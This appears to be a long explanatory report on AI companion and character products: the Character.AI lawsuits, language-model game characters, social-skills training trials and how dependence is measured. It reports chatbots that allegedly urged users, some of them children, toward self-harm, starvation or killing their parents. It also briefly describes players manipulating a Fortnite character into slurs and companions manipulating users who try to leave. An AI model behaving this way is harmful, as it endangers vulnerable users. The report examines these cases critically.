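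In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, before any court had resolved these disputes. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or seek to reopen it. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the settlement included the founders and that the defendants had settled four other cases. One family had alleged that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings, and the terms were not public. By then, the company had announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s.

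### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026, the day after a filing announced the Garcia settlement. The state called it the first US regulatory suit against a chatbot company (Swift, 2026, *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*). Coleman alleges violations of consumer-protection and data-protection law and seeks civil penalties and a court order against the company (The Record, *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*).

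In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), Kentucky Attorney General Coleman alleges that the characters were designed to attract children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Some imitated figures from *Bluey*, *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, while others called themselves psychologists or doctors. He alleges that the founders knew of the risks from their work at Google on an earlier chatbot, which Google had declined to release. He quotes one of them, Shazeer, as saying in 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". He also alleges that children could get around the later restrictions by entering a false birth date.

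Some of Coleman's quotations support him less well than others. "Characters are good at pretending to be real", which he presents as a marketing promise, comes from a help page for users who suspected that a person was typing the replies. It seems meant to reassure them that they were talking to software.

The first version of the complaint had many passages blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, five days before the company entered bankruptcy. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the complaint's examples from 2025. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked them as a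 mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

If the email is genuine, a user had warned the company about this kind of reply. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing doesn't give everyone's age, though Coleman alleges that at least some were children. A user might have set up a cruel character or steered the story toward abuse, which would help explain the replies but hardly excuse sending them to a child in distress.

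These examples also don't fit well with the claim that the company put engagement first. A character who asks for loyalty gives a user a reason to return, but calling the user ugly may drive them away. The abusive replies seem more likely to come from a model imitating a bully and a safety filter failing to stop it. Pressure for engagement could still have contributed indirectly if the company kept its filters loose to avoid spoiling stories. Internal records of how it set those filters would be better evidence than the transcripts.

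The company did not immediately respond to Horwitz about the unredacted filing, but it has said that it prioritises users' safety. When the suit began, it said it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). Google, which is not a defendant in the Kentucky suit, told Horwitz that it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour. But he ran his test after the company had added tools for users in crisis, so it is weak evidence of what the chatbots did in 2025.

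## Games: characters that talk back

On a role-play app, the conversation is the product, but a character in a game also has a job, such as guarding a gate or covering a teammate. The software therefore has to connect what the character says with what happens in the game.

Game characters have traditionally followed scripts. A writer composes the lines, and the player picks from a few options that lead to more of them. Writing the lines costs money, but replaying them costs almost nothing, and the studio can test, translate and age-rate every line before release. A studio that uses a language model gives up these advantages in exchange for characters that can answer whatever a player says.

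### How a game character answers

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 research papers on game characters that use language models and on similar agents in virtual worlds. In the most common design, the software assembles one block of text for the model, as companion apps do, but also includes the state of the game.

Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a scene that users could build on their "islands", the games they make inside *Fortnite*. To enter a tournament, a player must reach a certain level and then persuade a character that they are worthy. The table uses a similar example, a guard at a city gate, with invented details for the guard and the share of the 42 papers that used each component.

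| Component | For the guard | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| State of the game | The player is at level 12 and the gate is shut | 69% |
| Rules for the answer | Reply in under 30 words and stay in the story | 69% |
| Recent conversation | The player has just claimed to be a famous knight | 60% |
| Lore (facts about the invented world) | The duke admits only proven fighters | 43% |
| Long-term memory | The player lied to the guard last week | 31% |
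| Safety filter | Software blocks an obscene reply | 5% |

The model returns a line for the guard to speak and a value in a fixed format, such as "admit" or "refuse". The game's ordinary code reads the value and opens the gate or leaves it shut, so the model can trigger only the actions the designer has listed. A careful designer also makes the code check the player's level, because a player at level 2 might persuade the model to admit them.

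Slow replies are a problem. Large models on remote servers took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond in the papers that measured it, while research on games usually recommends less than one second. In a study with 15-second waits, 40% of participants complained about the delay. Developers can use a smaller model or run a model on the player's device. They can also have a model write many versions of each line before release and let simpler software choose among them, which keeps most of the advantages of a script.

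Nearly all the papers relied on instructions to keep a character in its role, and only two built a filter that works during play. Most of these systems were research prototypes, and large platforms do more. Roblox's *Generative AI*, a guide for its game developers, states that users never receive content that its checks flag as breaking the rules.

### What a conversation is worth to a game

None of the 42 papers gives a figure for the cost of conversation. At the 5 cents an hour assumed in the earlier worked example, 100 hours of talk would cost a studio 5 dollars, and a game sold once brings in no further money to cover that. The studio must also keep its servers running for as long as people play, perhaps years after the last sale. It therefore has a reason to limit conversations or to run the model on the player's device.

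A live game is one that the studio keeps updating for years, often giving it away and selling outfits, characters or other items inside it. The same 100 hours of conversation still cost 5 dollars per player, but the studio can recover the money if players grow fond of a character and buy things connected with it. If one player in 20 spent an extra 100 dollars, that would cover the conversations of all 20. In the lifetime-value formula, attachment can raise both the monthly margin and retention. Because a small group of very attached players can pay for everyone else, the studio has a reason to design the character for that group.

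### Romance games with scripted characters

Romance games made money from players' affection for characters without needing a language model. *Love and Deepspace*, a mobile dating simulator that Infold Games launched worldwide in January 2024, is among the most successful. Players raise their affection level with several male characters and collect cards that show scenes with them.

Players get many of the cards through random draws, which they can pay for. This sales model is called gacha, after Japanese capsule-toy machines. A traditional romance game ends when the chosen character's story does, whereas a gacha game can keep adding cards for years.

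GamingonPhone's *Love and Deepspace generates nearly a billion in global revenue* puts the chance of drawing a top-rated card at 1.4%. If every draw were independent, a player would need about 71 draws on average to get one. About 37% of players would still have none after 70 draws, and 6% after 200. Many gacha games guarantee a prize after a set number of failures, which protects the unluckiest players but also gives those close to the guarantee a reason to keep drawing.

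The game earned an estimated $933.7 million in its first two years, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Love and Deepspace celebrates second anniversary as $1bn milestone draws near* (2026), which used data from the analytics firm AppMagic. Spending and daily users grew by more than 20% in the second year. Another firm, Sensor Tower, estimated $826 million after 15 months, so the total is uncertain. Even on AppMagic's lower figures, the game averaged about $117 million a quarter, not far below the $150 million that all AI companion apps took in on mobile in early 2026.

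Much of this money came in during short events. Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* reports a peak of $7 million in a day and more than $22 million from a single event. An attached player who plays briefly but buys at every event therefore brings in more revenue than one who plays for hours and never pays.

Attachment can also turn players against a company. In July 2026 Infold added a sixth love interest, Valko, and hundreds of thousands of players gave negative feedback. PocketGamer.biz's *Love and Deepspace hits record low with 68% spending decline* (2026) reports that the game's revenue that month was less than half its previous monthly low. Some players objected to having a sixth man at all, some suspected that the company had not designed him for women, and others linked him to a Japanese army unit that experimented on people during the Second World War. The figures don't show how much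 each complaint contributed to the decline.

*Love and Deepspace* shows that a studio can earn a great deal from players' attachment to characters who say the same lines to everyone. A studio could use a language model to tailor a character's sales pitch to each player. A character might remember that a player had a miserable week and suggest buying a new scene to cheer them up. This might raise spending, but it would also make the character's motives easier to doubt.

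### Three deployments

**Darth Vader in *Fortnite*.** In May 2025, Epic added a Darth Vader character that spoke with an AI version of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, announced the character with the support of Jones's family and stressed safety and consent. Players soon got Vader to swear and say slurs, and Epic had to issue a quick fix, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*. The following week, SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, filed a labour charge accusing Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions of replacing performers' work with AI without notice or bargaining.

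The trouble came from players manipulating the character, whereas in the farewell studies the characters manipulated users. It harmed Epic's reputation within days, so the company had a strong reason to fix it. A character that made players too attached would not embarrass the company in this way and might improve its engagement figures.

***Where Winds Meet*.** This free martial-arts game from Everstone Studio had about 190,000 concurrent players on Steam when PC Gamer published *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Players can type or speak to some of its characters. One player convinced a character that he had made the player's character pregnant. Kotaku describes another player who drew a character into sexual role-play and called her his wife, and reports that people also talked their way past tasks.

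These conversations can bring rewards. Mein-MMO's *How to Make Friends with Chai Bakun in Where Winds Meet* explains that befriended characters send gifts through the game's chat at irregular intervals, so having more friends brings more gifts. Unpredictable rewards are good at sustaining habits because any visit might bring one. But once players have befriended a character, they don't have to keep talking to it to receive gifts. We also can't tell from the gifts whether players who befriend characters spend more money.

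From 17 June to 1 July 2026, the South Korean company KRAFTON tested Ella, an AI teammate, in its shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. GamesMEA's *KRAFTON unveils PUBG Ally Duo beta with AI teammate* describes a mode in which one player teams up with her and discusses movement, equipment and strategy aloud. To develop her, KRAFTON rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*.

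Ella's language model is small enough to run entirely on the player's device, which KRAFTON says keeps delays very short. The company also pays nothing for each extra hour of conversation, which removes the main financial reason to keep conversations short. For now, the length of the match limits them instead.

### Rules on romance, and what children meet

Since 30 July 2026, creators of *Fortnite* islands have been able to publish them with AI characters that players can talk to. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbid these characters from playing "a date, romantic partner, or other intimate companion", but allow mild romantic themes elsewhere on an island. The rules also forbid characters that offer medical or mental health guidance, and attempts to get around the safety systems.

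The ban covers what a builder designs, but players may still flirt with a character designed for something else, such as selling coffee. In *Where Winds Meet*, a player led a character into sexual role-play. A rule for designers would not have stopped that, so a filter has to catch such exchanges during the conversation.

Roblox, another platform where users make the games, bans romantic and sexual content more generally. Its *Clarifying Our Policy on Romantic and Sexual Content* (2025) extended the ban to anything that implies sexual activity and announced that unrated games would be open only to their developers. Developers who use an outside AI model are responsible for its output to players and must send its text through Roblox's chat system.

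Almost any builder can make the AI characters that children meet on *Fortnite*. Examples in Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* include a grumpy cat who thinks aliens have taken its owner and a cosmic entity that tries to talk players into pressing a button. Children need a parent's permission to talk to AI characters. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* adds that players can report bad replies and that characters direct anyone who mentions self-harm to professional help.

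Epic suggests that a builder could add a special instruction for when a player tries to leave the entity's room without pressing the button. Companion apps use the same opportunity when a user says goodbye. This is much less troubling in the game, because the player knows that resisting the entity is the puzzle.

Builders could earn more by making characters that hold players' attention, because Epic Games pays eligible builders according to players' engagement with their islands. Epic's *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) also promised them data on how players use the conversations, which could help them see which characters to imitate. Epic runs the models and has warned that it may limit use, citing capacity. A limit on conversation would also reduce Epic's costs and restrain builders.

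### Play time, wellbeing and attachment

Large studies of ordinary games give little reason to treat long play as harmful in itself. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) combined six weeks of publishers' records for 38,935 players of seven games with three surveys of the same people. It found little or no evidence that play time affected wellbeing in either direction. Players' motivations seemed to matter more. Recorded play time is stronger evidence than players' own estimates, but a minority can still be harmed when the average effect is small.

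The study also predates conversational characters of this kind, so it can't show what happens when someone plays to spend time with one. Hours with a character who asks about a player's divorce may affect people differently from hours on a racing game, even if the logged playtime is the same.

Experiments on language-model characters have mostly examined other questions. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, randomly assigned 130 people to play a game about a campus festival with either scripted or AI characters. Talking with the AI characters took more mental effort, partly because players had to put their thoughts into words and partly because they didn't know what answer to expect. But players in the scripted version chose from set options, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of free conversation. The extra effort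 may partly explain why many players prefer scripted dialogue.

*Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a planned experiment that addresses attachment more directly. Each participant will play three 20-minute sessions with an ordinary chatbot character and three with a character in a world that keeps a record of events, with half the participants doing these in the reverse order. The researchers will compare how attached people feel to the characters. They have not yet reported results, and six short sessions would provide little evidence about a bond that develops over months.

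Evidence on spending is even harder to find. A studio could produce it with a randomised test like Chai's, comparing purchases by players who meet a talking character with purchases by those who don't, especially among the biggest spenders.

### What limits the risk, and what removes the limits

Much of what protects players in games comes from features that designers added for other reasons. A goal gives the conversation a purpose beyond the relationship, and an ending gives the player a point to stop. Other players interrupt, laugh at a strange reply or want to start the next match. Studios have to consider what a character might say to a child when they seek an age rating, although lines generated during play are hard to rate in advance.

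It also helps if characters forget what players tell them. Epic's system clears the conversation after each round, so a character can't bring up in later rounds what a player confided. This makes friendships with characters shallower, but it gives builders less to exploit.

These limits are easy to remove. Many live games have no ending, and in a mode for one player and one AI teammate, nobody else is there to interrupt. In China, TMTPost's *AI游戏陪玩，是个伪需求吗？* (the title asks whether anyone really needs AI gaming companions) describes assistants that sit at the edge of the screen, praise the player and join in with jokes. Because they run outside the game, the conversation can continue after a match ends. The article also describes AI teammates in the shooter *Peacekeeper Elite* that have celebrity voices and offer emotional comfort as well as tactical help.

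A character becomes much more like a companion if it remembers what players tell it about their lives and contacts them outside the game. The friends in *Where Winds Meet* already send gifts through the game's chat. If a studio delivered those messages as phone notifications and let a character mention the player's bad day at work, its product would be a companion app that includes a game.

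## Social-skills training: practice partners that should become unnecessary

Game studios want players to come back, but a social-skills product succeeds when its user gets on better with people and no longer needs it, even if a company that charges by the month then loses a customer. Usage figures can't show whether a learner who stops in week five has finished or given up, so finding out requires a test with another person.

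### How the training works

*Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) divides training between an AI partner, which plays someone the learner finds hard to talk to, and an AI mentor, which comments on what the learner said. The two need different instructions because the partner may be unreasonable or mistaken, while the mentor should rely on expert knowledge. A full course has five steps.

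1. **Scenario.** The designer picks a skill and breaks it into behaviours that an observer could count. For handling conflict, these might be asking what the other person needs, proposing a compromise and avoiding threats.
2. **Simulated partner.** The learner talks to, say, a colleague who is angry about a missed deadline.
3. **Feedback.** The mentor picks out a line, explains its likely effect and suggests another. The learner can go back and try again from the same point, which no human conversation allows.
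4. **Rising difficulty.** The partner gives way less easily and drops fewer hints, and the mentor comments less often.
5. **Practice with people.** The learner tries the skill with a friend or coach, then in ordinary conversations.

Software can't provide the last step, and a company can easily leave it out. Ziems and colleagues want AI mentors whose benefits last after people stop using them, so that learners don't come to depend on the AI.

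### Noora and transfer to human conversation

Lynn Koegel, who helped develop Stanford's chatbot Noora, said in Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* that much research shows autistic students improving within a program but not in real life. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested for both kinds of improvement in a randomised trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35, reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Half used Noora for about four weeks while the others waited.

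Noora reads out a remark, such as "My current job is too stressful". The user labels it positive, neutral or negative, then replies. GPT-4 grades the reply and explains the grade. The researchers asked users for ten replies a day, five days a week. They also wrote or checked all the remarks in advance and didn't let users start conversations, partly so that nobody would use Noora as a friend.

To measure transfer, a specialist held a 20-minute video conversation with each participant before and after the four weeks. In each conversation, the specialist gave the participant at least five openings for an empathetic reply, such as "I woke up with a really bad headache this morning". The share of suitable replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group. The specialist knew the participant's group in only two of the 30 final conversations.

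That is a large gain, but the trial was small. The groups started 12 points apart, so part of the Noora group's rise may be unusually low scores returning toward the average. The researchers also weakened the randomisation by replacing the first ten people assigned to Noora, after a fault had shown them remarks that didn't call for empathy. About a third of users improved only a little. The waiting group had no other training, so the trial can't show how Noora compares with a human coach. The researchers also didn't examine whether the gains lasted or helped anyone to make friends or keep a job.

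Scores in the app were a poor guide to how well users talked with people. Of the 14 users with enough data, ten improved in the app, by an average of 13 percentage points. One person whose score in conversation with people rose from 20% to 100% had already scored 88% in their first 50 attempts with Noora. They could already reply kindly when prompted, so they probably gained the habit of doing so unprompted.

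*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second study, in which job coaches tested three autistic hospital interns by working emotional remarks into the day. One intern's rate of empathetic replies rose from about 50% to between 75% and 100%. The researchers staggered the interns' start dates, which makes a coincidence less likely, but a study of three people can't show how often the training would work. A larger trial may help, with a planned enrolment of 540 (FindATrial, *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*) and a follow-up one month after training (Power, *AI Modules for Improving Social Communication in Autism*).

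### Rehearsing an argument

In *Rehearsal* (2023), Shaikh, Chai and colleagues gave 40 people a short video and a written summary on how to handle conflict. Half also practised on simulated conflicts, with an AI that suggested better replies. Both groups had up to 25 minutes. Each participant then argued by text about a new situation with a researcher who didn't know who had practised.

People who had practised appealed to the two sides' interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5. They used threats or coercion less often, 1.0 times compared with 2.9. They did not do significantly better on a quiz about the strategies, so the practice seems to have improved their behaviour more than their knowledge.

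This was a limited kind of transfer to a human. The argument took place in the same session, and the researcher followed rules much like the simulator's, retaliating against threats and yielding after repeated cooperation. A real colleague may stay angry however well the learner behaves.

### What the coach adds

Practice without feedback may teach very little. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 US adults held three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some participants received comments from an AI coach, some watched two videos totaling 92 seconds, some had both and some had neither.

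Among people who only practised, 2.9% improved by more than measurement error could explain. The figure was 9.0% with the videos, 21.6% with the coach and 26.3% with both. The coach raised the average score by 0.98 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people) and the videos by 0.55. A minute and a half of video therefore had more than half of the coach's average effect, so it is a good benchmark for coaching apps.

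Kumar and colleagues measured performance only in chats with an AI, so they did not test whether the skills carried over to conversations with people. Another AI scored the replies, although human judges largely agreed with its rankings. Participants' own opinions were almost unrelated to their scores. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding well, while the AI judge rated only 9% as doing so effectively. Shaikh and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which people rated themselves as less cooperative after training that had made them more cooperative. A company will therefore learn little about users' actual skills by asking whether they feel more skilled.

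Other studies examine the feedback itself. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned more than 90 novice counsellors to simulated practice with or without AI feedback. Both groups practised with AI, so the study can isolate the value of feedback but cannot show whether the software works better than ordinary teaching. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) compared ways of reviewing a practice session among 25 students in a psychotherapy course.

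### AI patients and human actors

Medical schools already pay actors to play patients, so AI patients have a demanding standard to meet. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a virtual woman with incurable cancer. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) studied a patient chatbot added to an ordinary course. Two other trials compared AI patients directly with people playing patients: *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*.

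| Trial | People | Comparison | Final measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haut and colleagues | 51 students and clinicians | 30 minutes with the AI or with reading material | Video call with an actor, scored by blinded actors | AI group gained 9 points more out of 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 students | Ordinary course with or without the AI | University exam, marked by examiners | No significant difference |
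| Tyrrell and colleagues | 378 students | AI or human actors | Students' ratings of their own skills | AI did slightly worse |
| *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients* | 82 students | Two hours with AI or human patients | Communication checklist | 18.5 with AI, 17.3 with humans |

The AI's advantage depends on what the other group did. It beat reading, which involves no practice, but made no detectable difference when added to a course that already included practice and feedback. With only 22 students in the AI group, that trial could have missed a modest benefit. Where students who practised with AI patients did better than those who practised with human ones, they also completed slightly more sessions (4.1 on average, compared with 3.8), so convenience may explain part of their lead. Doing well with an actor or in an exam also does not guarantee that a student will talk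 well to a frightened patient.

### Interviews and social anxiety

Research on job interviews offers less evidence that skills transfer. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital interviewer that bases its questions on a job advert and the user's CV. It reports 1,564 sessions from 101 accounts and says that in 93.7% of sessions the questions fitted the intended job better than other jobs. These figures measure use and relevance, not success at real interviews.

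*Social robots in adult psychiatry* describes an earlier study that came closer to measuring transfer. Fifteen autistic young adults had mock interviews with a person on days one and five. In between, seven practised with a remotely controlled robot and eight studied common questions. The researchers measured confidence and a stress hormone at the human interviews. Those measures are useful if nerves are the problem, but they don't show whether anyone answered better.

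In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 adults in online therapy for social anxiety to receive feedback from either a human or an AI whose text a psychologist had reviewed. They misled some participants about the source to separate the effect of the feedback from that of participants' expectations. The AI served as a coach rather than a simulated stranger to practise with.

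University researchers ran most of these studies and don't rely on learners' monthly payments, so the results are weak evidence about subscription apps built to keep customers. Koegel told Dolan that most available apps haven't been scientifically validated, and that researchers seldom measure learners' gains outside the apps.

### What an unrealistic partner teaches

A practice partner that agrees too easily teaches people that any approach works. When Shaikh and colleagues only told GPT-4 to act out a conflict, it began offering solutions even if the user had offered none. Another version, which scored how close the conflict was to resolution, stayed angry whatever the user did. Their final system chose the character's next strategy and updated the score before writing each line, so the character softened only after several cooperative replies.

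A short demonstration would not have shown the difference. In the first three messages, evaluators ranked the simple version about as highly as the final one (0.60 and 0.58, where 1 means always ranked first). In the last three, the simple version fell to 0.29 and the final one rose to 0.82.

A simulated partner can also be too forthcoming. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) analyzed 64 text sessions in which a student played the client and 74 in which an AI did. Human clients used 59% of their sentences to explore the problem, compared with 45% for the AI, which revealed its problem sooner and moved on to solutions.

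The trainees also steered the conversation less with the AI. Steering, such as mentioning the time limit or asking the client to take turns, made up 12% of their sentences with the AI and 23% with human clients. A patient, orderly partner therefore gives trainees less practice at managing someone who interrupts or wanders off the subject. The comparison used Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly small model, and its human clients were also acting, so the gap between a current model and a real client could be smaller or larger.

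Many simulated people are also too articulate. Kumar and colleagues told theirs to express concerns and emotions in two or three sentences at a time. Someone in distress may just say "I'm fine", and a learner who has practised only with simulations that explain their feelings may believe them.

Ziems and colleagues also warn of stereotypes and caricature. If a model portrays an older employee as baffled by computers, a manager who rehearses with that character may learn to condescend to real older employees. Varying the characters helps only if they differ in more than name and age.

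More realism isn't always better, though. Noora makes one remark and grades the reply, unlike a real conversation, yet its users got better at talking with people. A simple exercise may be enough for a narrow skill such as acknowledging bad news. Realism matters more when the learner has to adjust to the other person's reactions, as in an argument or on a date.

### Flirting practice on Tinder

In April 2025 the dating app Tinder released *The Game Game*, which lets users practise flirting aloud with characters voiced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Players draw a card with a character and a chance meeting, such as a mix-up over luggage, and try to win a date or a phone number before time runs out (Global Dating Insights, *Tinder Introduces AI-Powered Flirting Game in Partnership with OpenAI*). The game gives feedback and a score of up to three flames. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *I tried Tinder and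 OpenAI’s new flirtbot*, found the voices eerily realistic and the scenarios funny.

The game has some features of good training. YPulse's *Tinder launched a new AI game to help users practice flirting* (2025) reports that Tinder limited each play to three minutes to keep the focus on meeting real people. Tinder released the game for a limited time, so it was unlikely to become a long-term substitute for dating. It was also partly a promotion, and Al-Sibai, in *Tinder Deploys AI-Powered Singles That Automatically Shoot Down Your Rizzless Attempts*, found it embarrassing.

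The game's goal of getting a phone number is more questionable than its time limit. A real conversation can go well and still end without a number because the other person isn't interested. Someone learning to date needs to notice this and stop, but the game's goal gives players a reason to persist. A better exercise would sometimes include a character who doesn't want a date and give full marks for ending the conversation gracefully.

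The flames measure only how well a user does with the AI. Tinder could test whether the skills carry over to people by offering the game to a random half of interested users, then comparing how often the two groups' matches reply, agree to meet or block them. But a dating app has the same conflict of interest as a training app, since a user who finds a lasting partner has little reason to keep subscribing.

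### The masking objection

Some autistic people object to the aim of this training, however well it works. *Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, argues that the Stanford project equates empathy with a narrow set of non-autistic signals and trains only one side of the conversation. It draws on the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If the misunderstanding is mutual, teaching only autistic people to adapt puts the whole burden on them. It may also teach masking, or hiding autistic traits to fit in, which many autistic people describe as exhausting.

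Details of the Noora trial give the objection some support. Users correctly labelled the emotion in a remark 93% of the time, so they mostly recognised what the speaker felt but lacked the expected words. When one user answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too", Noora marked it wrong for shifting the focus to the user, but human raters thought the reply was fine. The raters agreed with 85% of Noora's marks in a sample split about evenly between replies marked right and wrong.

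Non-autistic people aren't necessarily good at this either. Kumar and colleagues recruited a broad sample of US adults, and very few showed understanding effectively before or after training. The same software could teach autistic people's coworkers to explain themselves more clearly or to recognise "me too" as sympathy.

Koegel and colleagues reply that many autistic people want this help, and that 51 of the 53 people they asked said they wanted to improve their social lives. Noora also accepts many kinds of answer, and in the human conversations even "Bummer" counted as empathetic. Koegel says in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* that the aim is to make conversation easier, not to provide an AI friend.

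The learner's choice is a good answer for an adult who wants to get through small talk at work, but a weaker one for an 11-year-old, who may agree because a parent has already signed the form. The trial's main measure can't settle the dispute, because a person who has learned to mask and one who has become more at ease could give identical replies. Future trials could ask participants how tiring conversations are and how often they hide their natural reactions. If participants gave more suitable replies but also became more exhausted, the training would have helped other people while harming the learners.

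### An eight-week programme

Suppose an employer buys a programme for 200 staff who want to respond better when colleagues share good or bad news. Half of them, chosen at random, start immediately, and the rest start after 16 weeks. All figures for this programme are invented.

The outcome measure is a 20-minute video conversation with a stranger, who mentions ten pieces of news. A rater who doesn't know the learner's group counts the learner's suitable replies. Learners take the test at the start and in weeks 4, 6, 8 and 16. They also record how many conversations they have with people each week, and whether these leave them drained.

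| Weeks | AI sessions a week | Feedback from the AI coach | Planned conversations with people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | After every reply | 1 |
| 3–4 | 4 | After each session | 2 |
| 5–6 | 2 | Once a week | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | None | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | None | 4 |

A learner finishes early after giving at least seven suitable replies out of ten on two tests in a row. Koegel and colleagues excluded people who already scored above 60%, because they didn't need the training, so seven is a reasonable target. Requiring two passes guards against luck. Someone who can handle only half of such moments has a 17% chance of scoring seven or more on one test, but only a 3% chance of doing so on two in a row. Learners who haven't passed by the end of week 8 stop then, and the employer offers them a human coach instead of more time with the AI.

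The employer should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Reasonable criteria would be a gain of less than ten points over the waiting group, loss of more than half that gain by week 16, or fewer conversations with people. With 100 people in each group and scores that varied as much as in the Noora trial, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, so a ten-point gain would be unlikely to arise by chance.

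| Average result | Start | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable replies to the AI, week 8 | 55% | 85% | 92% |
| Suitable replies to people, week 8 | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Same measure in the waiting group, week 8 | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Suitable replies to people, week 16 | 30% | 58% | 31% |
| Conversations with people a week, week 8 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Unscheduled AI sessions a week, week 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

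The successful programme beats waiting by 27 points, and the failed one by two. A report based only on the app's own data would make the failed programme look better, because its learners score higher with the AI and still open it six times a week after their sessions should have ended. If learners paid by the month, the failed programme would also bring in more revenue.

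## Dependence: what the studies measure and find

An employee who keeps opening a practice app after the course has ended may depend on it or may simply like it. Researchers can't distinguish the two from session counts, or from message counts on a companion app. They have to use other measures of dependence, and these differ quite a lot between studies.

### Five conditions that look alike in usage data

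Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening. Any of these terms might describe her.

| Term | Meaning | What it would look like in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time or messages | Two hours every evening |
| Attachment | An emotional bond | She would grieve if the app closed |
| Emotional reliance | Turning to the AI for comfort or help with feelings | She talks to it after a bad day |
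| Emotional overreliance | Reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy | She has stopped confiding in friends and lets it decide whether she should leave her boyfriend |
| Addiction | Loss of control over use that continues despite serious harm | She is losing sleep and may lose her job, and has tried to stop several times |

Heavy use, attachment and reliance can each occur without the others. Someone writing a long fantasy story may use an app heavily without any attachment, and someone who opens it for ten minutes after a panic attack relies on it without using it much.

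The boundary between reliance and overreliance is the hardest to draw. People who use an AI for facts rely on it too much if they accept its wrong answers. Requests for comfort have no right answer, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that setting a limit by intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. They instead look in what users write for signs of overreliance, such as handing important judgements to the AI.

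### Overreliance in 114 conversations

Nguyen and colleagues organised these signs into a taxonomy of relational risks that separates how people rely on an AI from what happens to them as a result. Drawing on earlier research, they listed 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 harms. The harms affect the individual, a particular relationship, or the person's wider social life.

They set aside pure storytelling and applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people coded each conversation, and a label counted only if a majority agreed. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and at least one observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%).

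A single message was enough for a conversation to count toward the 63.2%, so the figure isn't really a rate of overreliance. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages. The figure isn't a rate of harm either, because the coders saw no harm in at least 60 of the 72 conversations counted.

The most common behaviours were also the mildest.

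| Behaviour | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing private life | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 |
| Depending on it for emotional support | 16 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgements | 13 |
| Calling the bond exclusive | 5 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

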